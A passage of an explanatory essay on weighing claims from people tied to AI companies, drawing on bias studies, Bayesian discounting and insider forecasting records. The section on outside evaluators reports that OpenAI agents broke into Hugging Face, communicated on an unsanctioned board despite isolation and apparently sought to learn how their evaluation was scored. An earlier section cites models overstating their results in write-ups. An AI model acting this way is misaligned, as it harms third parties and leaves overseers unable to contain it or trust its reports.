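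Their argument about timing is weaker than it looks, because reviewers in a small country often know who trained with whom without reading a form. Their argument about ability is better, although it fits the 2004 applications better than the 1995 ones, because Wennerås and Wold were explaining scores for the applicant's competence, which reviewers gave separately from scores for the project. Even so, publication counts are a crude measure of competence, and a reviewer's colleagues may have known something about the applicant that no database recorded. Li (2013) set out to separate that kind of knowledge from bias among grant reviewers in the United States.

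Allowing for other factors can make an apparent bias disappear. *Potential bias in peer review of grant applications*, a study of the Swiss National Science Foundation, found that a gap between male and female applicants nearly vanished after adjustment for research topics and applicants' institutions. Scores also varied with who had nominated the reviewer, and adjustment hardly changed that variation. This gives some support to the idea that connections themselves affect judgement, though an unmeasured difference could still explain the result.

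### Whether friendship biases people more than money

The economist Bryan Caplan argues in *The Fantasyland of Conflict of Interest* that conflict-of-interest rules focus on money, which is a fairly minor cause of bias. Academics must disclose who funded their research but not their ideology or their friends, which Caplan thinks corrupt judgement more. Researchers whose results displease their friends risk losing those friends, even if nobody makes the threat aloud. Caplan adds that successful colleagues who like you can do more for your career than a grant, because they can bring you into their own projects.

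Caplan argues that the rule-makers never measured what biases people, and assumed greed was the main source of bias because blaming greed sounds better than blaming fanaticism or cronyism. He says mandatory disclosure of ideology and friendships would make much more sense than the present rules.

Caplan offers little measurement either. He says that a social scientist's politics predict their findings with more than 90 per cent accuracy, but gives no source for the figure. He also has a stake in the question, because he begins by complaining that hostile readers dismiss him as funded by the Koch brothers, two billionaires known for supporting libertarian causes. It would suit him if funding turned out to matter little. That doesn't make him wrong, but his essay should get the same scrutiny he wants for other people's.

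One of Caplan's readers explained the rules much as the National Academies did, saying that it is easier to draw a clear line around money. The reader also thought that a few funders do get the results they want, and gave the American drug enforcement agency in the 1990s as an example. Academics' ideology is usually visible in their published work, so requiring them to declare it would mostly let opponents make a new accusation, such as that someone is a socialist and didn't say so. Having to list friends might discourage people from befriending anyone on the other side.

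A commenter on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, believed that Open Philanthropy was reluctant to fund anyone trying to stop the AI companies. The commenter mentioned that Open Philanthropy's main donor had invested in Anthropic, but agreed with Caplan that friendship is often a bigger conflict of interest than money, and so found friendships between the two organisations' leaders "troubling". Others in the discussion attributed Open Philanthropy's choices to fear of bad publicity or a shortage of staff to assess technical research.

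The commenter's worry is reasonable, given how close some of those ties were, but the comment offers only weak evidence of bias. A funder that sincerely thought Anthropic was doing good would make similar grants, and its leaders might have become friends with Anthropic's leaders because they agreed. The comment also repeats Caplan's claim that friendship outweighs money, which most needs testing.

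Moore and his colleagues came close to testing it in two further experiments, each with 112 people. They formed groups of four: a buyer, a seller and an adviser to each. Everyone read about a company that was for sale, and the advisers helped their clients prepare to negotiate. Each adviser then gave the experimenter a private estimate of the company's worth, and earned a bonus if it was close to the $14 million that a panel of professors had settled on.

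In the experiment about money, the sellers' advisers privately put the value at $17.6 million on average and the buyers' advisers at $9.8 million. Some advisers got a flat fee of $9, some got more if their client got a better deal, and some could earn up to $10 if the client chose to reward them afterwards. These arrangements made no significant difference to the private estimates. Even advisers on a flat fee were biased, though favouring the client gained them nothing and could lose them the bonus.

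How advisers were paid affected what they told their clients. About half of those on a flat fee or a share of the deal endorsed the client's valuation as it stood. Only 17 per cent of those hoping for a reward did so, and most of the changes they suggested would have pushed the figure further in the client's favour. This is a small piece of evidence about people who hope for a job or a donation from an AI company, and it concerns what they say more than what they believe.

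The experiment about friendship paid everyone the flat fee and varied how well advisers knew their clients. Some advisers never met their client, some sat beside the client and only exchanged papers, and others chatted with the client for a few minutes about home towns and hobbies. The sellers' advisers again gave higher private estimates than the buyers' advisers, $16.5 million against $11.3 million, and getting acquainted made no significant difference. Advisers who never met their client were about $2 million less biased than the rest, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

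Caplan is right that people can become biased without being paid. Moore and colleagues found no support for his stronger claim that friendship distorts judgement more than money does, but their experiments were very unlikely to find any. Five minutes is too short to form a friendship, and a few dollars is a poor stand-in for shares worth millions. Each combination of role and condition had only about nine advisers, so even a fairly large difference might not have shown up.

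Friendship may still be harder to correct for than money. Moore and colleagues suggest that people who take a side for money can tell themselves they did it for the money, while people who do it out of loyalty more easily come to believe what they said. The advisers in general had little idea how much their role had biased them. Buyers' advisers thought it had lowered their private estimates by about $130,000, but those estimates were $4.2 million below the professors'. Asking a friend of an AI company "How biased are you?" is therefore unlikely to produce a useful number, though asking about the friendship itself is still worthwhile.

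The reader who defended financial rules was addressing what an institution can enforce. Someone deciding whether to believe an article about an AI lab has no rule to enforce and can take a friendship into account as soon as they learn of it.

Ideology is harder to estimate, because the experiments that assign sides at random deliberately cancel it out and so can't measure its strength. At AI companies, it often comes before the tie. Some of Anthropic's early staff, for example, presumably already believed that careful people should build powerful AI before careless people did. Such a person would probably defend the company's strategy even if they owned no shares in the company. A reader who attributes that defence entirely to salary will misjudge what the person would say after leaving.

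### Applying the results to AI companies

Nobody appears to have measured this kind of bias among people with ties to AI companies. The studies looked at law students, auditors, forensic experts and Swedish scientists, so it would be a mistake to apply their figures directly, for example by taking 30 percentage points off every forecast by an Anthropic employee.

The real effect could be larger than in the experiments. An engineer who has spent five years at a company, made most of their friends there and holds most of their wealth in its shares has far more at stake than a student randomly assigned a role. The experiments also mostly recorded anonymous or private answers. People speaking publicly about a friend's employer have to consider the friend's reaction, and may soften a criticism they privately believe.

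But most of the experiments also told people to argue for a side or told them what the client wanted to hear, and arguing a case may create much of the bias. A housemate of an OpenAI researcher has no such assignment and may hear more complaints about the company than praise. The researchers also deliberately chose ambiguous cases, because clear ones would have left little room for bias. A tie should matter much less on a question with a plain answer, such as whether a company published a test report before releasing a model. The participants also all read the same file, whereas people with real ties often know things that outsiders don't.

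The published evidence may look stronger than it is, since a striking bias is easier to publish than a null result. The closest replication of the lawsuit experiment found a much smaller effect, and the newer research on expert witnesses is mixed. These are reasons to start with moderate discounts.

### Which ties deserve a large discount

The ranking below is a judgement based on the studies and, where they don't help, on common sense. No experiment has compared these ties with one another. A small discount means reading the claim almost as if a stranger had made it. A medium discount means wanting support from someone without the tie before relying on the claim for anything important. A large discount means giving the claim about as much weight as a statement from the company's press office, at least where nobody else can check it.

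| Tie | Discount | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Founder, executive or current employee with equity | Large | Pay, colleagues and pride in the work usually pull the same way |
| Spouse or long-term partner of one of these people | Large | The couple usually share the money, and criticism has a cost at home |
| Close friend or housemate of an employee | Medium, or large if the claim is about that person's own work | Loyalty can bias people without money, but it is to the friend more than to the company |
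| Reliance on a funder with a stake in the company | Medium | The speaker needs the next grant, though the funder may not care about this claim |
| Hope of a job at the company or donations from its staff | Medium | The speaker has a reason to please, mostly in public |
| Former employee who still holds equity | Medium | The money remains, and the old role may still colour their view |
| Former employee with no equity who left years ago | Small, unless the departure was bitter | Habit and friendships may remain, but little else does |
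| Acquaintance, or a single modest fee in the past | Small | Brief acquaintance and small payments made no clear difference to private judgements |

Criticism of a company from someone tied to a rival deserves the same discount as praise from someone with an equivalent tie to the company itself. An OpenAI employee with equity who calls Anthropic reckless belongs in the first row.

Marriage is in the top group even though none of these studies measured it, because a spouse usually has both a financial and a personal interest and would find it very hard to give up either. Friendship is lower mainly because it varies so much. Some people argue with their friends about work every week, and others would never criticize them in print.

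Ties to the same company can overlap, so counting each one separately can exaggerate their effect. For example, an employee's spouse who lives with the employee and shares the equity has one very strong tie rather than three. A speaker with ties to both Anthropic and OpenAI may be fair about which of the two is more careful but still biased about whether governments should restrict both.

The discount for the hypothetical writer with a close friend at an AI lab would start at medium. That is probably right if the friend works in sales and the writer praises the lab's safety testing. If the friend ran the tests, the discount should be large, because the writer is in effect judging a friend's work. It should be small if the writer had published the same opinion of the lab's testing before meeting the friend.

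## Sorting the claim by what the speaker knows and what others can check

The friendship that makes the hypothetical writer lenient toward the lab may also be the only reason the writer knows anything about it. Economists have studied how personal ties both improve and impair judgement in medical research funding and in the stock market.

### When ties make people better judges

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) asks committees of working scientists to score grant applications. In *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation*, Li (2017) tested whether reviewers who work close to an applicant's subject judge the application better or just more favorably. Li counted a reviewer as close if they had cited the applicant in the previous five years.

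Scientists tend to cite good researchers, so applicants whom reviewers have cited may simply deserve higher scores. In an earlier draft, Li (2013) addressed this problem by using a difference between reviewers. NIH committees have temporary members and permanent ones, who serve four-year terms and have more influence. Li compared applicants at the same meeting who had been cited by the same number of reviewers but by different numbers of permanent members. These applicants should have been about equally good, but some had more influential reviewers close to their work.

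Li also needed to know how good the rejected projects were. Scientists often apply for these large grants with research they have nearly finished, and publish it even if NIH turns them down. So Li looked for papers on the same subject that came out too soon for the grant to have paid for them, and counted how often other scientists cited them.

Reviewers' knowledge should help strong applicants and hurt weak ones, while favouritism should help both. Li found signs of both knowledge and favouritism in almost 100,000 applications. In the draft of Li's paper, each extra permanent committee member close to an applicant's work raised the chance of funding by 3.1 per cent, about as much as raising the application's quality by a quarter of a standard deviation. But committees were also better at telling good projects from bad ones when a permanent member knew the area.

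The close reviewers' knowledge slightly outweighed their bias. Excluding them would have lowered the average quality of the projects NIH funded by around 3 per cent, according to the American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017). In the published paper, Li concludes only that the benefits "weakly dominate" the costs, and Li warned that favouritism could still discourage newcomers from entering a clubby field.

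A simple model in Li's draft shows why a biased reviewer can be worth hearing. A committee wants to fund a project only if its expected quality is above some bar, *U*. An unbiased reviewer recommends the project when their own estimate is above *U*. A reviewer who gets a private benefit *B* if the project is funded recommends it when their estimate is above *U − B*. The committee can still learn from the biased reviewer, because a "no" is strong evidence against the project and a "yes" rules out the worst projects. But if *B* is large enough, the reviewer will recommend so many poor projects that the committee should ignore them.

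Stock analysts provide a second test, because their advice can be checked against later share prices. *Sell‐Side School Ties* (Cohen, Frazzini and Malloy, 2010) studied analysts who had gone to the same university as a senior officer of a company they covered. Their recommendations on that company beat other recommendations by up to 6.60 per cent a year.

The advantage seems to have come from private information. In 2000 American regulators adopted Regulation FD, which stopped companies from telling favoured analysts important news before everyone else. Before the rule, the advantage was 9.36 per cent a year, and afterwards it was nearly zero. In Britain, where the rules on such disclosures did not change, the advantage lasted throughout the period.

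A personal tie to an AI company can bring loyalty without knowledge, which makes it less useful as evidence. Someone whose housemate complains every evening about rushed safety tests may know a lot, but someone whose housemate keeps strictly to a confidentiality agreement may not. It helps to ask a speaker with such a tie, "Has your friend told you anything about this, or do you just trust them?"

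Former colleagues also seem useful. *Ties That Bind* (Bradley, Gokkaya and Liu, 2019) found that analysts who had once worked with a company's executives forecast its earnings more accurately. Both their buy and sell recommendations were more informative, so they were evidently willing to deliver bad news about people they knew. People who know a subject well can also be harsher about it. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* (Gallo, Sullivan and Glisson, 2016) cites an experiment with anonymous applications in which the reviewers closest to the topic gave harsher evaluations.

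However, people are more likely to check the judgments of analysts and grant reviewers than those of a friend of an AI lab. Investors find out within months whether an analyst was right, but almost nobody goes back to check what a housemate said about a company's safety culture. An analyst who keeps flattering old classmates will lose clients.

### Two questions for each claim

The value of an inside view changes from one sentence to the next, so a reader should sort claims before deciding how far to trust the person:

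1. Split the statement into parts that could be true or false separately.
2. Ask of each part whether the speaker could know it first-hand. Someone who ran a test knows the result. Someone who heard about it at dinner knows what a friend said. Nobody knows first-hand what a company will do next year.
3. Ask whether a person with no tie could check it, and whether anyone has.
4. If the claim is too vague for either question, ask the speaker for a sharper one.

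| Could the speaker know it first-hand? | Can an outsider check it? | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Look for the check. Once someone has done it, the tie hardly matters |
| Yes | No | Listen carefully. The speaker may be the best witness there is, but the tie matters most here |
| No | Yes | Skip the speaker and go to the evidence |
| No | No | Ask who told them. Until that person can be questioned, treat it as rumour or opinion |

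"The lab tested the model carefully" is too vague to sort. If pressed, the writer might say that six people tested the model for five weeks and that the lab delayed the release by ten days to fix the problems they found. The friend could know all of that, and a published test report could later contradict it. The writer should say that they only heard it from the friend.

### OpenAI's mathematics manuscripts

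On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, containing solutions to, or progress on, 372 mathematical problems. OpenAI obviously wanted to impress people, but that motive matters very little for the mathematics. The Xena Project, which promotes computer-checked mathematics, reported in *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) that about 45 per cent of the manuscripts came with proof code that a computer can check. The checking program, Lean, accepts a proof only if every step follows from the earlier ones, whoever wrote it. A person still has to confirm that the code states the right problem, but any mathematician in the field can do that.

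Checking the other manuscripts takes longer because it requires human readers. OpenAI withdrew three the next day because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* (2026). Readers had only had a day to look, so three in 722 is not a final error rate. They can keep looking for mistakes without OpenAI's permission.

Some claims about the manuscripts do rest on OpenAI's word. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who follows AI closely, reported in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. Both details affect how good the model looks. It made progress on about one problem in eleven, and that would be less impressive if people had coached it. The proofs can't show how many problems the model failed on or how much help it had, so a reader can accept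 the theorems and still treat the single-prompt claim as the company's description of its own product.

### Anthropic's 26 per cent

In a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from under 1 per cent in February. Anthropic is best placed to know, because it has the code, the records and the staff. But the estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and outsiders cannot repeat those ratings because the work is confidential.

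It also depends on what "led" means. A person who chose the question and threw out two-thirds of the results might reasonably say they led the work.

Models may be unreliable judges of this kind of work. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Epoch AI, 2026) tested whether two models could invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent, and both models overstated their results in their write-ups. This makes human checks on the ratings more important, though it doesn't refute Anthropic's figure, because inventing a method is much harder than leading routine work under supervision.

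The rise since February is probably more reliable than the 26 per cent itself, because if the ratings were equally generous in both months, Claude's share still grew a lot. That reasoning fails if Anthropic used a different rating model in August, or if the ratings are biased towards the style of newer models.

Anthropic could make the figure much easier to trust by letting outside researchers rate a random sample of the same tasks without seeing the models' scores. Until then, the figure belongs in the second row of the table. It's unclear whether the company would want to overstate or understate it, because a high number may attract investors but also alarm regulators.

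### The disputed assurances about the frontier

When Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024, it said the largest version, Opus, outperformed its peers on most of the common tests. This surprised some people, who thought Anthropic had promised to stay behind its competitors.

Dustin Moskovitz, an early Anthropic investor, came away from talking to Dario Amodei believing that the company was committed not to "meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch". A pseudonymous writer who talked to Amodei in October 2022 remembered something similar, that Anthropic would build frontier models for safety research but release only its second-best ones and wait for a competitor to go first.

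People at Anthropic gave different accounts. One researcher had looked into the company's strategy before joining and never got that impression. The researcher remembered a vaguer plan to think carefully about when to release models, and attributed the story to an honest misunderstanding that grew as people repeated it. Other employees said that staying behind might have been a rough priority in the early years but was never a policy. A critic replied that another employee had described the idea as widespread in 2022. The researcher saw that employee's message and disagreed about what it meant.

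Amodei's public remarks are consistent with either account. In one interview he said that Anthropic "shouldn't be racing ahead", but should do its safety work on models "reasonably close to state of the art". But a leaked pitch to investors predicted that the companies with the best models in 2025 and 2026 would get too far ahead for anyone to catch. Several critics saw a contradiction, but the pseudonymous writer didn't, because a company could keep its best model private and still be far ahead of any newcomer. People also disagreed about whether Claude 3 had advanced the frontier or only caught up with OpenAI's year-old GPT-4.

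Moskovitz and the writer know first-hand what they heard, but not what Amodei meant by it. The employees who never heard a promise know only that nobody made one to them, which is weak evidence about a private conversation with an investor. The many people who have since repeated Moskovitz's account on forums add no new evidence. No recording has come out, and even critics accept that Anthropic never made the commitment publicly.

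We can therefore reasonably believe that at least two people got much the same impression from talking with Amodei. It would be a mistake to conclude that he made a firm promise or deceived anyone. He may have spoken loosely, or changed his mind when ChatGPT set off a race later in 2022.

Anyone who gets an assurance like this should write it down the same day, then ask the company to confirm it in writing and state what would break it. If the company won't do that, the assurance should carry very little weight in a decision to invest, take a job or reassure the public.

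### The pledge to pause

Anthropic publicly pledged to pause if the risks grew too high, so people can check the pledge without relying on memory. The company dropped this unilateral commitment in February 2026, and the organisers of a later statement calling Anthropic unsafe cited that decision.

Even if everyone who wrote the original policy in 2023 meant it, and a friend correctly vouched for their sincerity, a reader who therefore expected a pause would have been wrong. People know fairly well what they intend today, but they can only forecast what they will do in three years, with competitors catching up and investors waiting. A personal tie helps a speaker judge people's intentions much more than the pressures they will face.

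An outsider may even make a better forecast. One person who joined the argument about Claude 3 late thought it implausible that a company with hundreds of staff and billions of dollars of investment would hold back its best work for long, whatever its leaders had said. That judgement required only a general idea of how companies behave in a competitive industry.

The wording of a pledge can also leave room for disagreement. A commenter warned in 2024 that readers of Anthropic's scaling policy could have quite different ideas of what would make the company stop. Karnofsky argues that rigid promises can turn out badly. If he is right, a company acting in good faith will sometimes drop a promise, so sincerity is an even weaker guide to what it will do.

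When someone with personal ties to an AI company says "They'd stop if it got dangerous", it helps to ask who would decide that it had, what stopping would cost the company, and who could force the company to stop. If the company itself would decide, stopping would cost billions, and nobody could force it to stop, the claim is better evidence of the speaker's opinion of the leaders than of what will happen.

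### How insiders' forecasts have fared

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), the forecaster and writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of predictions about AI and found that nearly everyone had expected too little progress. He found that company leaders were slightly too optimistic, while AI experts expected slower progress than occurred. Superforecasters, the people with the best record at predicting world events, were among the furthest off.

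Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the two companies had reached $100 billion by July. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 published AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a major open problem in mathematics. OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one, the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid flow, in September 2026, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). Todd concluded that when company leaders predicted something within six months, a reader would have done well to expect it in six to 18 months.

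AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an anonymous scorecard, looks much worse for the insiders. By August it had settled five well-known forecasts and marked four as missed, including three from the heads of AI companies. Elon Musk expected AI to be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, Sam Altman expected AI agents to join the workforce that year, and Amodei expected AI to write 90 per cent of code.

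The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the scorecard counts a forecast as missed if it comes true a few months late, whereas Todd was interested in how far off people were. By September 2026 Claude was writing more than 90 per cent of Anthropic's own code contributions, according to a securities filing that Infobae reported in October. Amodei's forecast was wrong for 2025, but it was less than a year late at his own company. The scorecard also focuses on the most prominent predictions, which are probably bolder than most.

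Todd's scoring has limits too. It covers one period in which AI moved unusually fast, so anyone inclined to optimism would have looked good. A slower 18 months might have made the same leaders look foolish. Todd also had a reason to like the result, because critics had accused Todd of falling for company hype in an earlier article. But Todd reported personal misses as well, including a forecast that models would score 32 per cent on the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of 2026. They had reached 94 per cent by September.

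Even with those limits, the record is a strong reason not to ignore capability claims just because they come from insiders. Like Li's reviewers, company leaders are biased but better informed, since they see new models months before anyone else. Their advantage should be greatest in predicting what their next model will do and smaller in predicting how quickly other businesses will use it. A reader can often accept what such a forecast says will happen but expect it to happen later.

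No one seems to have scored safety commitments in the same systematic way. The pledge to pause clearly did not last, and neither did the assurance about the frontier, if it was one. But two cases from one company can't give a failure rate, especially because people write far more about broken promises than kept ones.

Still, safety commitments will probably fare worse than capability forecasts. A company that predicts a stronger model will spend billions to make the prediction come true, but it has to give up money to keep a promise to hold a model back, and the amount grows as the model gets better. A person's past accuracy about capabilities is therefore weak evidence that their safety assurances will hold.

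Some safety claims are easy to check, and readers should check them whoever makes them. In 2025 a critic wrote that Anthropic's policy did not publicly define ASL-4, its next level of safety precautions. An Anthropic employee called this false and pointed to two thresholds for that level in the policy. The employee's obvious tie to the company hardly mattered because anyone could read the document. The remaining disagreement was over whether naming the thresholds was enough to define the level.

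### False statements and slanted ones

Few biased sources say whatever suits them. In the 2022 essay *Bounded Distrust*, the blogger Scott Alexander imagines someone who distrusts Fox News and sees it report a mass shooting at a stadium, with live footage. That person should believe the report. Fox may slant its coverage, but inventing a shooting would be far outside its normal behavior, and other people would quickly find out.

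Alexander gives a Washington Post article about Abraham Lincoln and Karl Marx as an example of slant. The article suggested that Lincoln regularly read Marx, since he read a newspaper Marx wrote for. It mentioned that Marx had sent Lincoln letters, but not that presidents get thousands of letters from strangers. Most of its sentences were literally true, but a trusting reader would still have come away with a false belief.

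Honest speakers with ties to a lab also slip into slant much more easily than into fabrication. A friend of the lab who would never invent a safety test may mention the three that went well and forget the one that the lab cancelled. When a speaker says "We ran extensive tests", the lab almost certainly ran some tests, but whether they were extensive is doubtful. Readers should believe the plain factual part of a statement more readily than the rest, and then ask what a critic would have added.

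Missing words can be informative too. Alexander recalls that when the Soviet government announced a good harvest, people noticed it had not said "glorious" and expected to go hungry. If a company called its last three models "safe" and calls the new one "responsibly deployed", a journalist should ask why the wording changed.

Alexander admits that this is a hard skill. In his reply, *On Bounded Distrust*, Mowshowitz agrees with the central idea but thinks it is harder to apply than Alexander suggests, partly because the skill is "anti-inductive", meaning that a pattern may stop working once people rely on it. For example, if everyone believes any claim that contains a precise number, people who want to mislead will start using precise numbers.

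Another critic of the essay pointed out that a writer who says "They wouldn't lie about that," for example about a lab hiding a bad test result, is asking readers to trust the writer as well as the lab. This matters especially when the writer has ties to the lab, because an outsider can't tell whether the writer knows what the lab wouldn't do or is simply on its side.

How far a speaker will distort the truth also depends on the chance of getting caught. Alexander trusts reports that the 2020 American election was fair partly because so many institutions examined it, while hardly anyone looked closely at the article about Lincoln. A false figure in a securities filing can bring lawsuits, but a misleading impression given at a dinner party usually has no consequences for the speaker, even if it concerns something far more important. So when nobody can check a claim, there is less reason to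 assume that the speaker would only slant the facts and not say something false.

### What outside evaluators can confirm

An evaluator with enough access can check some claims that readers cannot. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had supposedly isolated from one another, had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Readers would have been unlikely to learn this from a friend of the company. METR was less certain of the agents' motives, but thought their main aim was to learn how the evaluation was scored.

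Evaluators are best at answering questions about events and test results. They can repeat a test, check whether a safeguard is switched on, or compare a company's public description with its internal records. It is much harder for them to show that the company gave them everything relevant, and even with full access they can't know what its leaders will do under pressure next year.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) reports that the SAFE AI Act, a draft bill in the US Congress, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. They could watch the company make a decision instead of reading a tidy account afterwards. But people who share an office for a year make friends and may start to think about their next job. Moving evaluators between companies periodically would limit this, though it would also lose some of what they had learned.

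The outside groups already have ties, such as METR's free use of the companies' models and Redwood Research's grant from Coefficient Giving. Less visible ties may matter too. *The Social Structure of Consensus in Scientific Review* (Teplitskiy, Acuna and colleagues, 2018) found that scientific reviewers favoured authors close to them in the co-author network, and that removing the closest reviewers would not eliminate the bias. AI safety is a small field, and an evaluator with no money at stake may have learned the subject from the same people as the staff under review. Including some evaluators from other fields, such as aviation safety or computer security, would help.

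Readers of an evaluator's report should check who chose the questions, what the evaluator asked to see but did not get, and whether the company could edit or delay the text. A report that lists refused requests is more useful than one in which the evaluator only thanks the company for its full cooperation.

If such a report confirms that the lab ran the tests the writer described, readers no longer need to consider the writer's friendship when judging that claim. The friendship is still relevant to the claim that the model is safe to release, which also depends on how much risk people find acceptable.

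## Working out how much to discount

Two readers who agree on a "medium discount" may still disagree about what to believe. Simple arithmetic can show where they differ. The figures below are illustrative and describe a hypothetical writer, so the arithmetic can show which guesses matter most but can't give a precise verdict.

The writer claimed that the lab's new model is safe to release. The calculation only works if that claim is clearly true or false, so "safe" here means that the model causes no serious harm in its first year.

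### Turning a statement into a probability

Suppose a reader starts out thinking the model is 50 per cent likely to be safe. This starting belief is the *prior*. On that prior, 100 of 200 models like this one would be safe and 100 would be unsafe. Suppose also that a neutral reviewer, who has no tie to any lab, calls 80 of the safe models and 20 of the unsafe ones safe. The reviewer is right in 80 of those 100 cases, so a reader who hears "safe" from this reviewer should now be 80 per cent confident that the model is safe.

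The writer, whose close friend works at the lab, calls models safe more readily, including 95 of the safe ones and 60 of the unsafe ones. Of those 155 "safe" verdicts, 95 are right, or 61 per cent. A "safe" verdict from the writer is still some evidence that a model is safe, but much weaker evidence than one from the reviewer.

Odds make the same calculation quicker. Odds compare the chance that a claim is true with the chance that it is false, so 50 per cent is odds of 1 to 1 and 80 per cent is odds of 4 to 1. The *likelihood ratio* is how much likelier the speaker is to make the statement if it is true than if it is false. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a belief on new evidence, then says:

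*posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio*

The posterior is how strongly the reader should believe the claim after hearing the statement. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds turns them back into a probability.

- Neutral reviewer: 1 × (80 ÷ 20) = 4, and 4 ÷ 5 = 80 per cent.
- Writer with a friend at the lab: 1 × (95 ÷ 60) = 1.58, and 1.58 ÷ 2.58 = 61 per cent.

The discount is the drop in the ratio from 4 to 1.58, assuming that without the friendship the writer would have judged as well as the reviewer.

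The conclusion also depends on the reader's prior. A reader who starts at 80 per cent will reach 86 per cent after hearing the writer, while one who starts at 20 per cent will reach only 28 per cent. They applied the same discount but started with different views of the lab, so arguing about the writer's friendship won't settle their disagreement.

### Which guess matters most

The writer's 95 per cent hardly affects the result. If the writer called every safe model safe, the reader's confidence would rise from 61 per cent to only 62.5 per cent. The other rate, how often the writer says "safe" of an unsafe model, matters far more:

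| How often the writer calls an unsafe model safe | Likelihood ratio of "safe" | Chance the model is safe if the writer says "safe" | Chance the model is safe if the writer says "unsafe" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4.75 | 83% | 6% |
| 40% | 2.38 | 70% | 8% |
| 60% | 1.58 | 61% | 11% |
| 80% | 1.19 | 54% | 20% |
| 95% | 1 | 50% | 50% |

The most useful question about a claim from someone with ties to a company is whether they would have said it even if it were false. In the bottom row, the writer is equally likely to say "safe" whether or not it is true, so the statement gives no evidence either way.

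The small, medium and large discounts suggested earlier might correspond to ratios of about 3, 1.6 and 1.1. These would raise a prior of 50 per cent to 75, 62 and 52 per cent. A reader who finds one of these results absurd should change the guess behind it.

### Statements against interest

The writer would call only 5 of the 100 safe models *unsafe*, and 40 of the unsafe ones. If the writer gives this warning, the ratio is 5 ÷ 40, or 0.125, and the chance that the model is safe falls to 11 per cent. The same warning from the neutral reviewer has a ratio of 20 ÷ 80, or 0.25, and lowers the chance to 20 per cent.

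The writer's praise is therefore weaker evidence than the reviewer's, but the writer's criticism is stronger. It is a *statement against interest*, one that harms the speaker's interests or that the tie would discourage them from making. Someone in the writer's position would seldom say such a thing without cause, even if they aren't unusually brave or honest.

Research on cancer drugs gives a rough idea of how rare it can be for people to criticise their funders' products. In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman cites a review which found that 38 per cent of studies paid for by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of those paid for by drug companies. The gap doesn't prove that the companies' researchers were biased, since companies may pay mainly for studies of drugs that already look promising. But doctors should take notice when a company's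 own study reaches an unfavourable conclusion about its drug.

This extra weight depends heavily on how many safe models the writer would wrongly call unsafe, which is hard to guess. If the number is 10 instead of 5, the warning is worth no more than the neutral reviewer's. If it is 1, the chance that the model is safe drops to about 2 per cent. Readers should therefore look for other reasons the writer might have to criticise the lab, such as a quarrel with the friend, a job offer from a rival or a wish to look independent.

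Some statements only seem to go against the speaker's interest. A founder who warns that the company's next model could be dangerous is also telling investors that it is powerful. Admitting that the company skipped a test it had promised to run brings no such benefit. Karnofsky's support for a worldwide pause went against his household's financial interest, so it is good evidence of what he believes, but much weaker evidence of how careful Anthropic is.

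Speakers can also make their praise more believable by admitting a small fault, as in "The lab's paperwork is a mess, but its testing is superb." The remark about paperwork deserves extra weight, but the remark about testing still needs the usual discount.

### When the tied speaker knows more

Suppose the writer's friend ran some of the tests and talks about them freely. The writer might then call 98 of the safe models safe, but only 35 of the unsafe ones. That ratio of 2.8 means that the word "safe" raises the reader's confidence that a model is safe to 74 per cent. A neutral commentator who has only read the press release might call 60 of the safe models safe, and 40 of the unsafe ones. That ratio is 1.5, which raises the reader's confidence to only 60 per cent.

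The well-informed writer is more useful despite the friendship, as Li's grant reviewers were despite their favouritism. The neutral commentator would be equally useful only if the writer called about 65 of the 100 unsafe models safe.

However much a speaker knows, their reliability limits how much the reader can learn from them. *Argument Content and Argument Source* (Hahn, Harris and Corner, 2009) models how the strength of evidence combines with the reliability of the person reporting it. In the model, the source may be reliable or unreliable. To find the chance of hearing a report if the claim is true, the reader works out that chance for each kind of source, then averages the two, weighted by how likely each kind is. The reader then does the same for the case where the claim is false, and divides the first result by the second to get the likelihood ratio.

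For example, a reader might think there is a 40 per cent chance that the writer is frank and knows the truth, and a 60 per cent chance that the writer would say "safe" regardless. The writer is then certain to say "safe" if the model is safe, and 60 per cent likely to say it if the model is unsafe. The claim is therefore 1 ÷ 0.6, or about 1.67, times as likely if the model is safe, which raises the reader's estimate that it is safe from 50 per cent to 62.5 per cent.

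The reader cannot get past 62.5 per cent by hearing about more tests if the only evidence for them is the writer's word. Fifty flawless tests would be excellent evidence if they took place as described, but a writer who would say "safe" regardless could describe fifty as easily as five. Hahn and colleagues show the same levelling off in their model, where only a fully reliable source can bring a reader close to certainty. To get further, the reader needs someone else to confirm the tests, or a reason to trust the writer more. A detailed and coherent account can provide some reason for trust, because it suggests that the writer knows the subject.

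People seem to combine source and evidence in roughly this way without calculating. Hahn and colleagues gave 97 sixth-form students in Wales short dialogues in which one person tried to convince another, for example that a drug was safe. The evidence was either one experiment or fifty, and it came from either the journal *Science* or a circular email sent by "excitingnews". The students rated how convinced the listener should be. Having fifty experiments instead of one raised the ratings more when the report came from *Science*, so a poor source reduced the value of good evidence.

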